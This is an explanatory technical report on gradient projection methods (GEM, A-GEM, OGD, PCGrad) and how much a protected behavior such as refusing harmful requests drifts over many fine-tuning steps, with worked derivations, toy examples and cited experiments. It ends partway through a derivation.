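# Does first-order gradient orthogonality preserve a behavior over many training steps?

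## What does it mean to train orthogonally to a behavior?

Training orthogonally to a behavior means teaching a neural network something new while changing something it already does as little as possible. At every training step, the developers work out which part of the planned change would affect the old behavior and subtract that part before applying the rest. Researchers developed the method in the late 2010s for image classifiers that learn several tasks in a row. They have since applied it to large language models, where the behavior to keep is often the refusal of harmful requests. The subtraction removes the effect on the old behavior exactly only when the step is infinitely small. Real training takes thousands of steps of finite size, and whether the method preserves the behavior over all of them is a separate question.

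Suppose a company wants to turn a chat model that refuses harmful requests into a mathematics tutor. It fine-tunes the model, continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, here worked solutions to word problems. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) describes this as ordinary practice and says developers expect the adapted model to keep refusing harmful requests. But fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) reports a nearly identical case, in which Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, was trained on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. A comparison of its responses to harmful and harmless prompts before and after training showed that its refusals had weakened. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct,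 a model of similar size, kept refusing after training on GSM8K but lost much of the behavior after training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, so the effect on refusals depends on both the model and the data.

### Two losses and one subtraction

A language model is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model performs badly on a chosen set of examples.

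The tutor case involves two losses. The new training reduces the training loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the worked solutions. The protected loss measures how well the model performs the behavior the developers want to keep. They might compute it on a hundred stored harmful prompts, each paired with a suitable refusal. A rise in the protected loss means the refusals are degrading.

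The gradient of a loss is the vector of its derivatives, one for each parameter. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases, and the vector points in the direction of steepest increase. Ordinary gradient descent moves the parameters the opposite way, by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the training loss and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that scales the step. Heimann and Jacob used a learning rate of 0.00002 in their main experiments. After each step, the training program computes the gradient at the new parameters and repeats.

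Now let p be the gradient of the protected loss at the same parameters. The dot product g·p comes from multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If it is positive, a small step down the training loss lowers the protected loss as well. If it is negative, the same step raises the protected loss. If it is zero, the two vectors are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, and the step does neither. Projection produces the zero case on purpose:

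g' = g − (g·p / p·p) p

Multiplying p by the fraction gives the part of g that lies along p. Subtracting this part from g leaves a vector g' with g'·p = 0, and the developers update the parameters by −ηg' instead of −ηg.

With only two parameters, we can work out the projection by hand. Let g = (1, −5) and p = (1, 1). Then g·p = −4 and p·p = 2, so the fraction (g·p)/(p·p) is −2 and g' = (1, −5) + 2(1, 1) = (3, −3). The dot product of (3, −3) with (1, 1) is zero. At a learning rate of 0.01, the original step is (−0.01, 0.05), and the predicted rise in the protected loss, based on the slope p, is 0.04. The projected step is (−0.03, 0.03), and its predicted rise is zero. Learning is slower, though, because the predicted fall in the training loss shrinks from 0.26 to 0.18.

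Of all the vectors orthogonal to p, g' is the closest to g. A small step along −g' still lowers the training loss, unless g is a multiple of p, in which case g' is zero and the model learns nothing from that step.

Published methods vary this procedure. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) takes p from the loss on stored examples of earlier tasks and applies the formula only when g·p is negative, so it leaves steps that would help the old tasks unchanged. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule for language models, taking g from a customer's data and p from a small set of safety examples. It also adds the safety gradient to the update, so it trains on the safety examples as well as protecting the model's behavior on them. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) projects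 against the gradients of the model's outputs instead of the gradient of a loss.

To protect several directions, one first converts them into mutually perpendicular ones, then subtracts the gradient's component along each. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, with the roles reversed from the tutor case. They train the model for safety while protecting general abilities such as truthfulness.

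### What "to first order" covers

The protected loss is a smooth surface over parameter space, and its gradient p gives the slope of the plane tangent to that surface at the current parameters. Close to that point, the plane approximates the surface well. On the plane, a step changes the protected loss by exactly the dot product of p with the step. This is the first-order term, the part of the change that grows in proportion to the step. An orthogonal step makes this term zero because it moves across the slope rather than up or down it. The surface curves away from the plane, however, so the protected loss itself can still change.

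Suppose the protected loss in the example is (x² + y²)/2 and the parameters are at x = 1, y = 1. The gradient there is (1, 1), as above, and the loss is 1. The projected step moves the parameters to (0.97, 1.03), where the loss is 1.0009, so the loss rises slightly even though the step is orthogonal to the gradient. With a learning rate ten times larger, the step ends at (0.7, 1.3) and the loss is 1.09, a rise a hundred times as large. Shrinking the step therefore shrinks the error much faster than the distance travelled. "No change to first order" means only that the error becomes negligible relative to the step as the step approaches zero.

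Orthogonality also holds only at the point where it is measured. At (0.97, 1.03) the gradient of the bowl is no longer (1, 1), so a direction that was orthogonal before the step is not quite orthogonal after it. Developers can recompute p at every step, which takes extra computation, or measure it once and keep using the frozen direction, which becomes less accurate as the parameters move. Recomputing does not remove the small rise within each step, and these rises may or may not stay negligible over thousands of steps.

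Researchers who use projection acknowledge this limit. Sun and colleagues warn that their result is local and first-order, not a global guarantee. Farajtabar and colleagues note that a larger learning rate makes a step more likely to leave the region where the approximation holds. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, they take the view that later training can undo orthogonality that holds at the start of fine-tuning.

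Two matrices describe what the gradient leaves out. One is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. It measures curvature, the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. The round bowl curves equally in every direction, but a neural network's protected loss may curve sharply along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest.

The Fisher information matrix measures how much a small parameter change in each direction shifts the model's output probabilities. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the model, of the log-probability gradient times its own transpose. When the protected loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved, its Hessian at the original parameters equals the Fisher matrix. Springer and colleagues rely on this case. The top eigenvectors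 of either matrix are the sensitive directions, the few along which a small move does the most damage.

### Continual learning and forgetting

The mathematics tutor is a recent example of an older problem studied in continual learning. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) defines continual learning as the study of how a model can keep acquiring new knowledge while retaining what it has already learned. In the usual experiment, a model learns one task after another, with little or no access to the earlier data, and researchers test it on every task so far. Forgetting is the loss of performance on an earlier task after later training, and severe loss is called catastrophic forgetting. The tutor has two tasks in this sense, first refusing harmful requests and then solving mathematics problems.

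*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced backward transfer as a measure of the effect. It is the final accuracy on an old task minus the accuracy just after the model learned that task, averaged over the old tasks. A negative value means the model has forgotten, and a positive one means later training improved its accuracy on the old tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues instead measure forgetting as the best accuracy the model reached on the task at any earlier stage minus its final accuracy. If a model scores 90% on a task when it first learns it, 92% after the next task and 84% at the end, its backward transfer is −6 points and its forgetting is 8 points.

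An average score can hide changes in individual answers, since a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others scores the same. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that remembering one fact does not make up for forgetting another, so they track each test item and count flips from right to wrong separately from flips from wrong to right. The same concern applies to refusals, because refusing a malware request that the model used to answer does not make up for explaining how to make a poison when it used to refuse.

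### Four things that "preserved" can mean

A developer who reports that fine-tuning preserved the refusals may mean that the loss on the stored examples stayed constant. The projection formula addresses this loss when p is a loss gradient, and the developer can check the loss using only the stored prompts. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato ask for slightly less. They require only that the loss on each old task's stored examples not rise, and they welcome a fall. But the loss is an average over examples, so it can stay constant while the model becomes more confident in one stored refusal and less confident in another.

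A stricter requirement is that the model's outputs on the stored examples stay constant, meaning that it assigns the same probabilities as before for every stored prompt. Constant outputs imply a constant loss, but not vice versa. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato point out that fixing the old predictions rules out any improvement on the old tasks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, add that copying the original model's outputs also preserves any mistakes, since that model may already comply with some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. They therefore treat training on stored refusals and matching the original model's outputs as different interventions, and test each alone and both together.

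The company presumably wants constant performance on unseen cases of the behavior, since its users will not send the stored prompts. Yi and colleagues give their method 100 safety examples and test the model on 1,000 prompts from a separate test set. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado store 500 examples and test on harmful prompts from four other collections.

The loss on stored examples can fail to capture the behavior in two ways. First, the examples may represent the behavior poorly; Lopez-Paz and Ranzato list a representative memory among their assumptions. Second, training uses the loss in place of the score that matters because, as Sun and colleagues explain, such scores are often impossible to differentiate or require too much computation during training. Choosing the score also takes care, since a model that refuses every prompt scores perfectly on harmful ones. Heimann and Jacob therefore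 subtract the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on harmful ones.

Finally, "preserved" can mean that the behavior survives further training without protection. If the company publishes the tutor's parameters, anyone can fine-tune them again without projection, so the earlier projection can help only through its effect on those parameters. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studies unprotected training on benign data with no examples of refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado train models on three tasks in succession (writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions) and measure harmful compliance after each.

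If p is the gradient of the loss on the stored examples, a single step orthogonal to p keeps that loss constant to first order. To keep the outputs constant to first order, the step must be orthogonal to the gradient of every output on every stored example, which means projecting out many directions instead of one. Neither condition guarantees that the behavior is preserved on unseen prompts, though it may be if their gradients resemble the stored ones. Nor does either condition guarantee that the behavior will survive later training without the projection. Even if the stored loss stayed constant for ten thousand steps, a tutor trained this way could still answer a harmful request in an unfamiliar wording.

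## How much drift builds up when every step is orthogonal?

The amount of drift depends mostly on how often developers recompute the protected direction. If they recompute it before every step, the errors add up slowly and smaller steps reduce the total, but if they keep using the original direction, the errors compound and smaller steps do not help. A second-order expansion of the protected loss shows why.

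### What a single step leaves behind

Let L be the protected loss, θ the current parameters and δ the step. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point, gives

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) = p·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

Here p and H are the gradient and Hessian of the protected loss at θ. The term δᵀHδ equals the squared length of the step times the curvature of the loss along the step. The smaller terms shrink at least as fast as the cube of the step length.

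An orthogonal step has p·δ = 0, so the largest remaining term is ½ δᵀHδ. For the earlier step (−0.03, 0.03) on the round bowl, whose Hessian is the identity matrix, this term equals the whole rise of 0.0009. Since δ = −ηg', where g' is the projected training gradient, the term is ½η² g'ᵀHg'.

The same error appears whenever straight steps are used to follow a curved constraint. *Adjoint-Based Enforcement of State Constraints in PDE Optimization Problems* (2023) reports that each iteration of projected descent misses a nonlinear constraint by an amount on the order of the step size squared. *Tikhonov-regularised projected gradient flow for equality-constrained bilinear quantum control* (2026) finds an error of the same order when the constraint fixes the total energy of a control pulse, and traces it to the constraint's second variation, the counterpart of the Hessian.

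An orthogonal step can also slightly improve the protected behavior, if the protected loss curves downward along the step. When the behavior is fully trained, its loss is at a minimum and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so to second order a step can only worsen the behavior or leave it unchanged. Elsewhere, a step may improve or worsen it, depending on the direction.

### Adding up the steps when the direction is recomputed

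Suppose the developers take N steps and recompute p before each one. The first-order term is zero every time, so the drift in the protected loss is the sum of the leftovers:

drift ≈ ½η² × (sum of g'ᵀHg' over the N steps)

If g'ᵀHg' averages c, the total drift is ½cη²N. Comparing two learning rates at the same N would be misleading, because the run with the smaller rate also learns less. For gradients of a given size, the length of the path the parameters travel is proportional to ηN. The total drift equals ½cη × ηN, so for a fixed path length it is proportional to η. A learning rate ten times smaller requires ten times as many steps to travel the same length, but each step adds a hundredth of the error, so the total falls to a tenth.

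As the steps shrink toward zero, training approaches what *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) calls a projected gradient flow. Along this continuous path, the protected loss changes at the rate −p·g', which is always zero, so the loss stays constant however far the parameters travel. Actual training takes short straight steps instead. Each step starts out tangent to the surface where the protected loss is constant but ends at a slightly different loss, and the next step starts from there.

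Robot simulations have the same problem with rigid joints, whose parts must stay a fixed distance apart. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes how small errors at each time step gradually carry the simulated machine away from its constraints, an effect called constraint drift. A smaller time step reduces the error but doesn't guarantee that the constraints hold exactly. Orthogonal training has the same weakness. Its projection doesn't bring the parameters back once they have drifted, so this requires a separate correction step.

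Under plain gradient descent the total also has a ceiling that does not depend on the number of steps. A small projected step lowers the training loss by about η|g'|², where |g'| is the length of g'. The squared length of the step is η²|g'|², or η times that fall. If λ is the largest curvature of the protected loss anywhere on the path, each leftover is at most ½λη times the fall in the training loss on that step. Adding these up gives

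drift ≤ about ½λη × (total fall in the training loss)

Suppose λ is 100, the learning rate is 0.00002 and the training loss falls by 1 over the whole run. The drift is then at most about 0.001, whether the run takes ten thousand steps or a million.

*Unconstrained Scheme for Geometrically Constrained Gradient Flows* (2026) makes this kind of argument for fields of vectors that must keep length one while their energy decreases. Each step is perpendicular to the current vector, so by Pythagoras' theorem the vector's squared length grows by the squared length of the step. The system can lose only a limited amount of energy, which limits the sum of these squares and therefore the total error. The argument applies less well to language models because they are usually trained on small random batches with adaptive optimizers, and their parameters keep moving after the average training loss has stopped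 falling.

The proportionality to η also depends on the steps being small. *Projection-free approximation of flows of harmonic maps with quadratic constraint accuracy* (2025) tests this numerically on the same kind of unit-vector problem. For one of the two flows, the error became proportional to the step size only at the smallest steps. The lowest error for that flow, about 0.00025, took 22,113 iterations with a step size of 1/65,536. A developer who measures drift at a large learning rate therefore cannot safely predict the drift at a smaller one by scaling it in proportion.

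### Why a frozen direction does worse

Now suppose the developers measure p once, at the starting parameters θ₀, and project every later step against that frozen direction p₀. Every step is orthogonal to p₀, and so is their sum D, the total displacement from the start. Expanding the protected loss around θ₀ gives

L(θ₀ + D) − L(θ₀) ≈ p₀·D + ½ DᵀH₀D = ½ DᵀH₀D

where H₀ is the Hessian at the start. The expansion now covers the whole journey at once, and the learning rate no longer appears. A run with steps ten times smaller and ten times as many ends in about the same place, so it has about the same drift. If the training keeps pushing in roughly the same direction, D grows in proportion to ηN and the drift grows with its square.

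The extra error comes from interactions between steps. If D = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N, then DᵀH₀D contains one term for each of the N steps and a cross term for every pair of different steps. A run of 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs. *Local vs Global continual learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) derives these cross terms for a network that learns a series of tasks, treating all the training on one task as a single displacement.

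Projecting against the frozen direction p₀ does not remove the cross terms. After a displacement D, the gradient of the protected loss has changed from p₀ to about p₀ + H₀D. The next step δ is orthogonal to p₀ but in general not to H₀D, so it causes a first-order change of (H₀D)·δ in the protected loss. Over the run, these changes sum exactly to the cross terms. When the developers recompute the gradient, they measure p₀ + H₀D, and projecting against it removes the whole effect.

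Suppose every step on the round bowl has the same length as (−0.03, 0.03). With a recomputed direction, each step raises the protected loss by 0.0009, so 1,000 steps raise it by 0.9. With a frozen direction, the parameters move along a straight line, and 1,000 steps raise the loss by 900. If the developers instead take 10,000 steps of a tenth the length, the total rise falls to 0.09 with a recomputed direction but stays at 900 with a frozen one.

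With the frozen direction, the loss can rise by at most ½λ|D|² to second order, where λ is now the largest eigenvalue of H₀. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) derives the same limit for ordinary training that starts at a minimum of the old task's loss, where the first-order term is zero without any projection. The loss reaches this limit only if D points along the direction of highest curvature. In a space with millions of dimensions, a random displacement is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so the actual drift is likely to be much smaller.

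Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested curvature and distance on Permuted MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are shuffled differently for each task. They compared ordinary training with settings that favor flat minima, such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a decaying learning rate. Forgetting fell to about a quarter of its level under ordinary training when they used these settings on the first task only, to about two thirds when they used them on the second task only, and to a twelfth when they used them on both. These settings also tend to reduce the distance, so the experiment does not separate the two factors cleanly.

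Continual-learning experiments roughly compare frozen and recomputed directions. Orthogonal gradient descent stores the output gradients at the end of each task and never updates them, while A-GEM recomputes its protected gradient from stored examples at every step. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained a small network with both methods on 20 tasks, each using the same handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. They raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 and kept the number of epochs (passes through the data) constant, so the parameters moved further at higher rates. Forgetting rose from 16 to 30 percentage points under orthogonal gradient descent, and from 12 to 16 under A-GEM.

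The direction of this result fits the analysis, but the methods also differ in whether they protect a loss or the outputs. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs split into ten tasks, A-GEM lost between 38 and 58 points, and orthogonal gradient descent, with a reduced memory, lost between 41 and 65. Using a freshly measured direction is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting.

Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning*, had earlier compared a frozen direction with no protection. They trained a network on five rotations of the digits at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.01, again with a fixed number of epochs. At the higher rate, orthogonal gradient descent forgot about as much as ordinary training. So did a variant that projected against the top eigenvectors of each old task's Hessian, measured at the end of that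 task. At the lower rate, both methods performed as well as gradient projection memory, which protects the inputs to each layer and forgot little at either rate. This fits the paper's theory, which guarantees that orthogonal gradient descent causes no forgetting only if the solutions to all the tasks lie close together.

### A worked example: following a parabola

A model with two parameters, x and y, shows both kinds of drift exactly. Let the protected output be f = y − x²/2, with a target of 0, and let the protected loss be ½f². This loss is zero, and the behavior perfect, everywhere on the parabola y = x²/2. The training loss is −x, so training increases x. The run starts on the parabola at (0, 0).

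The gradient of the protected loss is also zero at this point, so we can't project against it. We use the output gradient, (−x, 1), instead. To compare runs fairly, we scale every step so that x advances by s = 0.01. Two runs that reach the same x have then taken the same number of steps and made the same progress on the training loss.

**Frozen direction.** At the start the output gradient is (0, 1). A step orthogonal to it leaves y unchanged, so every step is (0.01, 0) and the run follows the x-axis while the parabola rises away from it. On the axis, f = −x²/2. After 100 steps, at x = 1, f = −0.5 and the protected loss is 0.125. A million much smaller steps would lead to the same point and the same loss.

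**Recomputed direction.** At the point (x, y), a step orthogonal to (−x, 1) points along (1, x), so the scaled step is (s, sx). The new output is

f_new = (y + sx) − (x + s)²/2 = f − s²/2

Each step therefore lowers f by exactly s²/2 = 0.00005, wherever it starts. The first three steps lead to (0.01, 0), (0.02, 0.0001) and (0.03, 0.0003), with f at −0.00005, −0.0001 and −0.00015. After 100 steps the run reaches (1, 0.495), just below the parabola. At that point, f is −0.005 and the protected loss is 0.0000125, one ten-thousandth of the loss with the frozen direction.

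By x = 10 the gap is much wider. The run with the frozen direction has f = −50 and a loss of 1,250, while the run with the recomputed direction has f = −0.05 and a loss of 0.00125.

With a frozen output direction, the protected loss grows as the fourth power of the distance x. The output drifts in proportion to x², and the loss squares that drift to give x⁴/8, so doubling the distance multiplies the loss by 16. The second-order formula predicts no increase, because the Hessian of ½f² at the start has curvature only along y, which makes ½DᵀH₀D zero for any displacement D along the x-axis. The loss is only 0.0000125 at x = 0.1, but further out it eventually overtakes any quadratic growth.

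With a recomputed direction, f equals −xs/2, so the drift in the output is proportional to the step size s, which matches the general analysis. The loss is half the square of f, so making s ten times smaller makes the loss at any given x a hundred times smaller.

Changing the starting point produces a negative leftover. If the run begins at (0, 0.005), slightly above the parabola, f starts at 0.005 and the same recomputed steps lower it. The protected loss falls from 0.0000125 to zero at x = 1. In this run the leftover reduces the loss only while f is positive, so the loss rises again as the steps take f below zero. At x = 2 the loss is back at 0.0000125 and still rising.

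### Refreshing the direction every K steps

Developers can save computation by recomputing the protected direction only every K steps. Between updates, the error grows with the square of the distance moved since the last one. On the parabola, a block of K steps of size s lowers f by (Ks)²/2. A run of N steps has N/K blocks, so f falls by NKs²/2 in total, which is K times the drift from recomputing at every step. The table gives the results for s = 0.01.

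| Direction measured | f at x = 1 | Protected loss at x = 1 | f at x = 10 | Protected loss at x = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every step | −0.005 | 0.0000125 | −0.05 | 0.00125 |
| Every 10 steps | −0.05 | 0.00125 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Every 100 steps | −0.5 | 0.125 | −5 | 12.5 |
| Once, at the start | −0.5 | 0.125 | −50 | 1,250 |

The same reasoning applies to a protected loss and its gradient. Each block of K steps leaves an error of order (ηK)², so N/K blocks leave a total of order ηK × ηN, the distance moved between refreshes times the distance moved over the whole run. If K stays fixed, the drift still vanishes as the learning rate goes to zero. But if the developers halve the learning rate, double the number of steps and keep the same number of refreshes, K doubles and the estimated drift stays the same. To control the drift, they have to limit how far the parameters move between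 refreshes.

Sun and colleagues varied how often they refreshed the protected directions while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for safety and protecting its general abilities. The clearest effect was on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on which the original model scored 3.33%. They first trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Without projection, the score fell to 1.57%. With a refresh every 2, 5 or 10 steps, it was 3.49%, 3.35% and 2.91%, respectively. When they measured the directions only once, it was 1.50%, so projection gave no protection on this test without refreshes.

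Supervised fine-tuning gave a similar result. The score was 0.79% without projection and 1.02% with frozen directions, but between 3.56% and 3.68% when the directions were refreshed every 5, 15 or 30 steps. Sun and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples in batches of 128, with one pass for preference optimization (about 78 steps) and three for supervised fine-tuning (about 234 steps). The frozen directions therefore stopped being useful within a few hundred steps at most.

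Curvature may be only part of the reason. Each refresh measures at the new parameters but also draws a new batch of reference examples, so a run with frequent refreshes protects a wider range of examples. The results also depend on the test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the frozen directions gave the highest score of any refresh setting under both kinds of training. Sun and colleagues report no error bars, so small differences between the intervals may be noise. But the drop on SimpleQA is large compared with the differences among the refreshed runs, and it appears under both kinds of training.

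Refreshing slowed training in these experiments, but training remained practical. Supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes without the method and 2 hours 56 minutes with it, at the standard refresh interval of 30 steps.

### Measuring the second-order term in real networks

The formulas above keep only the first two terms of the expansion, and the neglected terms can matter when the parameters move far. Lanzillotta and colleagues checked this in their 2023 paper by computing the full Hessian of a small digit classifier and predicting how much ordinary training on later tasks would raise the loss on earlier ones. At the low learning rate, the parameters moved an average distance of 1.23 and the old losses changed by 0.30. The second-order prediction was off by 0.15, about half of the actual change. At the high rate, the distance was 8.19, the change was 2.26, and the prediction was off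 by 1.55, about two thirds of the change.

For language models, the second-order prediction tends to be too high. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports fine-tuning runs on StarCoder, a code dataset, and compares the models' loss on their original pretraining data with the second-order prediction from the actual parameter change. The prediction was close at small fine-tuning learning rates, but it increasingly overestimated the loss at larger rates and for models with longer pretraining. In these runs, the quadratic term was a rough upper limit on the damage. The parabola is a counterexample to this as a general rule, because its quadratic term predicts no damage at any distance along a frozen direction.

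These comparisons cover a whole training run. Finding out how much of the damage a recomputed projection could prevent requires splitting the change in the protected loss at each step into a gradient term and a curvature term. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* does this for the language model Pythia-70M. The model is first fine-tuned on a narrow set of texts mixed with varying amounts of its original pretraining data. The proportion of narrow data is called the concentration. Training then continues on pretraining data alone, which tends to reverse the effect of the fine-tuning. At each step of this second phase, the analysis treats the loss on the narrow texts as the protected loss and computes its gradient term, p·δ, and its curvature term, ½δᵀHδ.

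The curvature term became more important as the concentration of narrow data increased. The fine-tuning loss was also sharper along the direction of the reversing updates, and this sharpness rose steadily with concentration. After fine-tuning on almost pure narrow data, later training therefore moved in a direction where this loss rose steeply. The paper concludes that curvature can erase a fine-tuned behavior even when the two gradients do not conflict, which is the condition projection is designed to create.

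The effect would matter most for a developer who teaches a model to refuse by training on refusals alone and then relies on projection to preserve that behavior. Based on the same measurements, mixing pretraining data into the safety training should leave a smaller curvature term to accumulate over later steps. The measurements do not show how large that term becomes under projection, because Pythia-70M was trained without projection and a projected run would have taken different steps.

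## Should the projection remove the gradient of the loss or of the outputs?

Removing the output gradients protects a well-trained behavior better than removing the loss gradient. When the model already performs the behavior well, the gradient of the protected loss is close to zero and carries little information about which steps will damage the behavior. The output gradients do not vanish, but there are many of them, so removing them takes more storage and leaves fewer directions for new learning. Published algorithms differ in which gradients they remove, and in whether they project at every step or only when a step would raise the protected loss.

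### Projecting against loss gradients

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato designed gradient episodic memory (GEM), which keeps a small set of examples from each old task. Ideally, the loss on each set would never rise above its level just before the new task began. They replace this goal with a condition on single steps, that no update may raise any of these losses to first order. Each training step then runs as follows:

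1. Compute g, the gradient of the training loss on the new data.
2. Compute the loss gradient of every old task at the current parameters, using its stored examples. Call these g₁, g₂ and so on.
3. If g has a non-negative dot product with all of them, update the parameters by −ηg as usual.
4. Otherwise, find the vector g̃ closest to g whose dot product with every old gradient is at least zero, and update by −ηg̃.

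The last step is a quadratic program, which means minimizing a squared distance under linear inequalities. It has one unknown per parameter, more than a million in the image classifier that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained. But the solution always has the form

g̃ = g + v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + …

where no multiplier v is negative. The program therefore only has to find one multiplier per old task, choosing them to make g̃ as short as possible. (The original derivation contains mistakes, which Zhou and Li (2021), in *A Fixed Version of Quadratic Program in Gradient Episodic Memory*, correct.) With a single old task in conflict, the answer is the projection formula from the beginning of this report.

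Computing a gradient for every old task at every step is slow. A-GEM, the averaged version of GEM by Chaudhry and colleagues, pools the stored examples and draws a random batch from them at each step. It uses the loss gradient on that batch as p in the conflict rule described earlier, so it needs only a dot product instead of a quadratic program. Each step protects only a sample of the memory, but over many steps the samples cover all of it.

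Averaging the old tasks' gradients can hide damage to one task. Suppose two old tasks have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new gradient is g = (−1, 2). The ordinary step raises the first old loss by η and lowers the second by 2η. GEM changes g to (0, 2), so the first loss stays constant. The average old gradient is (½, ½), and its dot product with g is positive, so A-GEM leaves the step unchanged. If the old tasks were refusing malware requests and refusing poison requests, A-GEM would let the first weaken as long as the second improved by more. Chaudhry and colleagues describe a trade-off in which GEM gives a better guarantee for the worst-affected task, while A-GEM is better for the average, because GEM may block a step that would have lowered the average loss.

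A similar rule comes from multi-task learning, in which a model learns several tasks at once and the data for all of them is available throughout. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two task gradients as conflicting if their dot product is negative. Its method, PCGrad, takes each task's gradient in turn and compares it with the others in random order. If two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from the first its component along the other task's original gradient. It then updates the parameters with the sum of the modified gradients.

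PCGrad treats the tasks symmetrically, so it trains on the old task as well as the new one. In the earlier example with g = (1, −5) and p = (1, 1), projection alone gives (3, −3). PCGrad also projects p against g, which gives about (1.15, 0.23), and adds the two results to get about (4.15, −2.77). At a learning rate of 0.01, the training loss is predicted to fall by 0.18 under both methods. The protected loss is predicted to fall by 0.014 under PCGrad and to stay the same under projection alone.

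With three or more tasks, removing conflicts one at a time can bring back a conflict removed earlier. Suppose one task's gradient is (−1, −1) and the others are (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Projecting the first against (1, 0) gives (0, −1), which conflicts with (−1, 1). Projecting the result against (−1, 1) gives (−½, −½), which conflicts with (1, 0) again. GEM would apply both constraints together, and the closest vector that satisfies them is zero. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, and that its reliance on random ordering suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

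Yu and colleagues argue that conflict is harmless by itself but does damage when one task's gradient is much larger than the other's and the loss curves strongly upward, because the first-order prediction then overstates the gain on the dominant task and understates the harm to the other.

### Projecting against output gradients

Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), by Farajtabar and colleagues, protects the network's outputs. For a classifier these are the logits, the scores that a function called softmax turns into probabilities. The procedure has two parts:

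1. At the end of each task, take a sample of its training examples (200 per task in the digit experiments) and compute the gradient of the correct class's logit on each. Make these vectors perpendicular to one another and to all vectors already in storage, then store them.
2. At every step of later training, subtract from g its component along each stored vector, and update the parameters with what remains.

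The program makes the vectors perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each new vector its components along the earlier ones. Without this step, removing the component of g along one vector can reintroduce a component along another. Suppose the output gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and g = (2, 3, 4). Subtracting the component along the first vector and then along the second gives (−1.5, 1.5, 4), which is not orthogonal to the first. Gram–Schmidt replaces the second vector with (0, 1, 0), and the projection then gives (0, 0, 4), which is orthogonal to both original gradients.

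OGD projects every update, whether or not it conflicts with earlier tasks. A method that protects the loss can allow a step that lowers it, but OGD is designed to keep each logit fixed, so a change in either direction counts as interference.

Farajtabar and colleagues freeze the stored directions because they assume that the old data is no longer available. Freezing them also means that developers don't have to keep private data. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2020) introduces a variant called OGD+, which keeps the old examples and uses them to recompute all the stored output gradients at the end of each task. This reduced forgetting on a small digit network, where the output gradients change substantially during training, but made little difference on larger networks, where they change less.

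| Method | What it stores | Directions it protects | When it measures them | When it projects | Directions removed per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEM | Examples of each old task | One loss gradient per old task | Every step | On conflict | At most one per old task |
| A-GEM | Examples of each old task | Loss gradient on a random batch from all old tasks | Every step | On conflict | At most one |
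| OGD | Output gradients | One output gradient per sampled example | Once, at the end of the task | Always | All stored directions, 200 per old task in the digit experiments |
| OGD+ | Examples and output gradients | One output gradient per sampled example | At the end of every task | Always | All stored directions |
| PCGrad | Nothing, since all data stays available | Loss gradient of every other task | Every step | On conflict | At most one per other task, from each task's gradient |

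### When the loss gradient vanishes

Suppose the tutor's refusals are fully trained, so that the protected loss is at a minimum. Its gradient p is then zero, and so is g·p for every g. The conflict test in GEM and A-GEM is never triggered, and every step goes through unchanged. The same would happen with a method that always projected against p, because there would be nothing to remove. The entire change in the protected loss comes from the second-order term, which here can only raise the loss or leave it unchanged. Projecting against the loss gradient therefore gives no protection for the next step.

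In practice, p is rarely exactly zero. The projection formula divides by p·p, so it removes the direction of a short gradient as completely as that of a long one. The difficulty is that this direction represents the behavior poorly. By the chain rule, the loss gradient on one example is

∇ℓ = r₁∇f₁ + r₂∇f₂ + …

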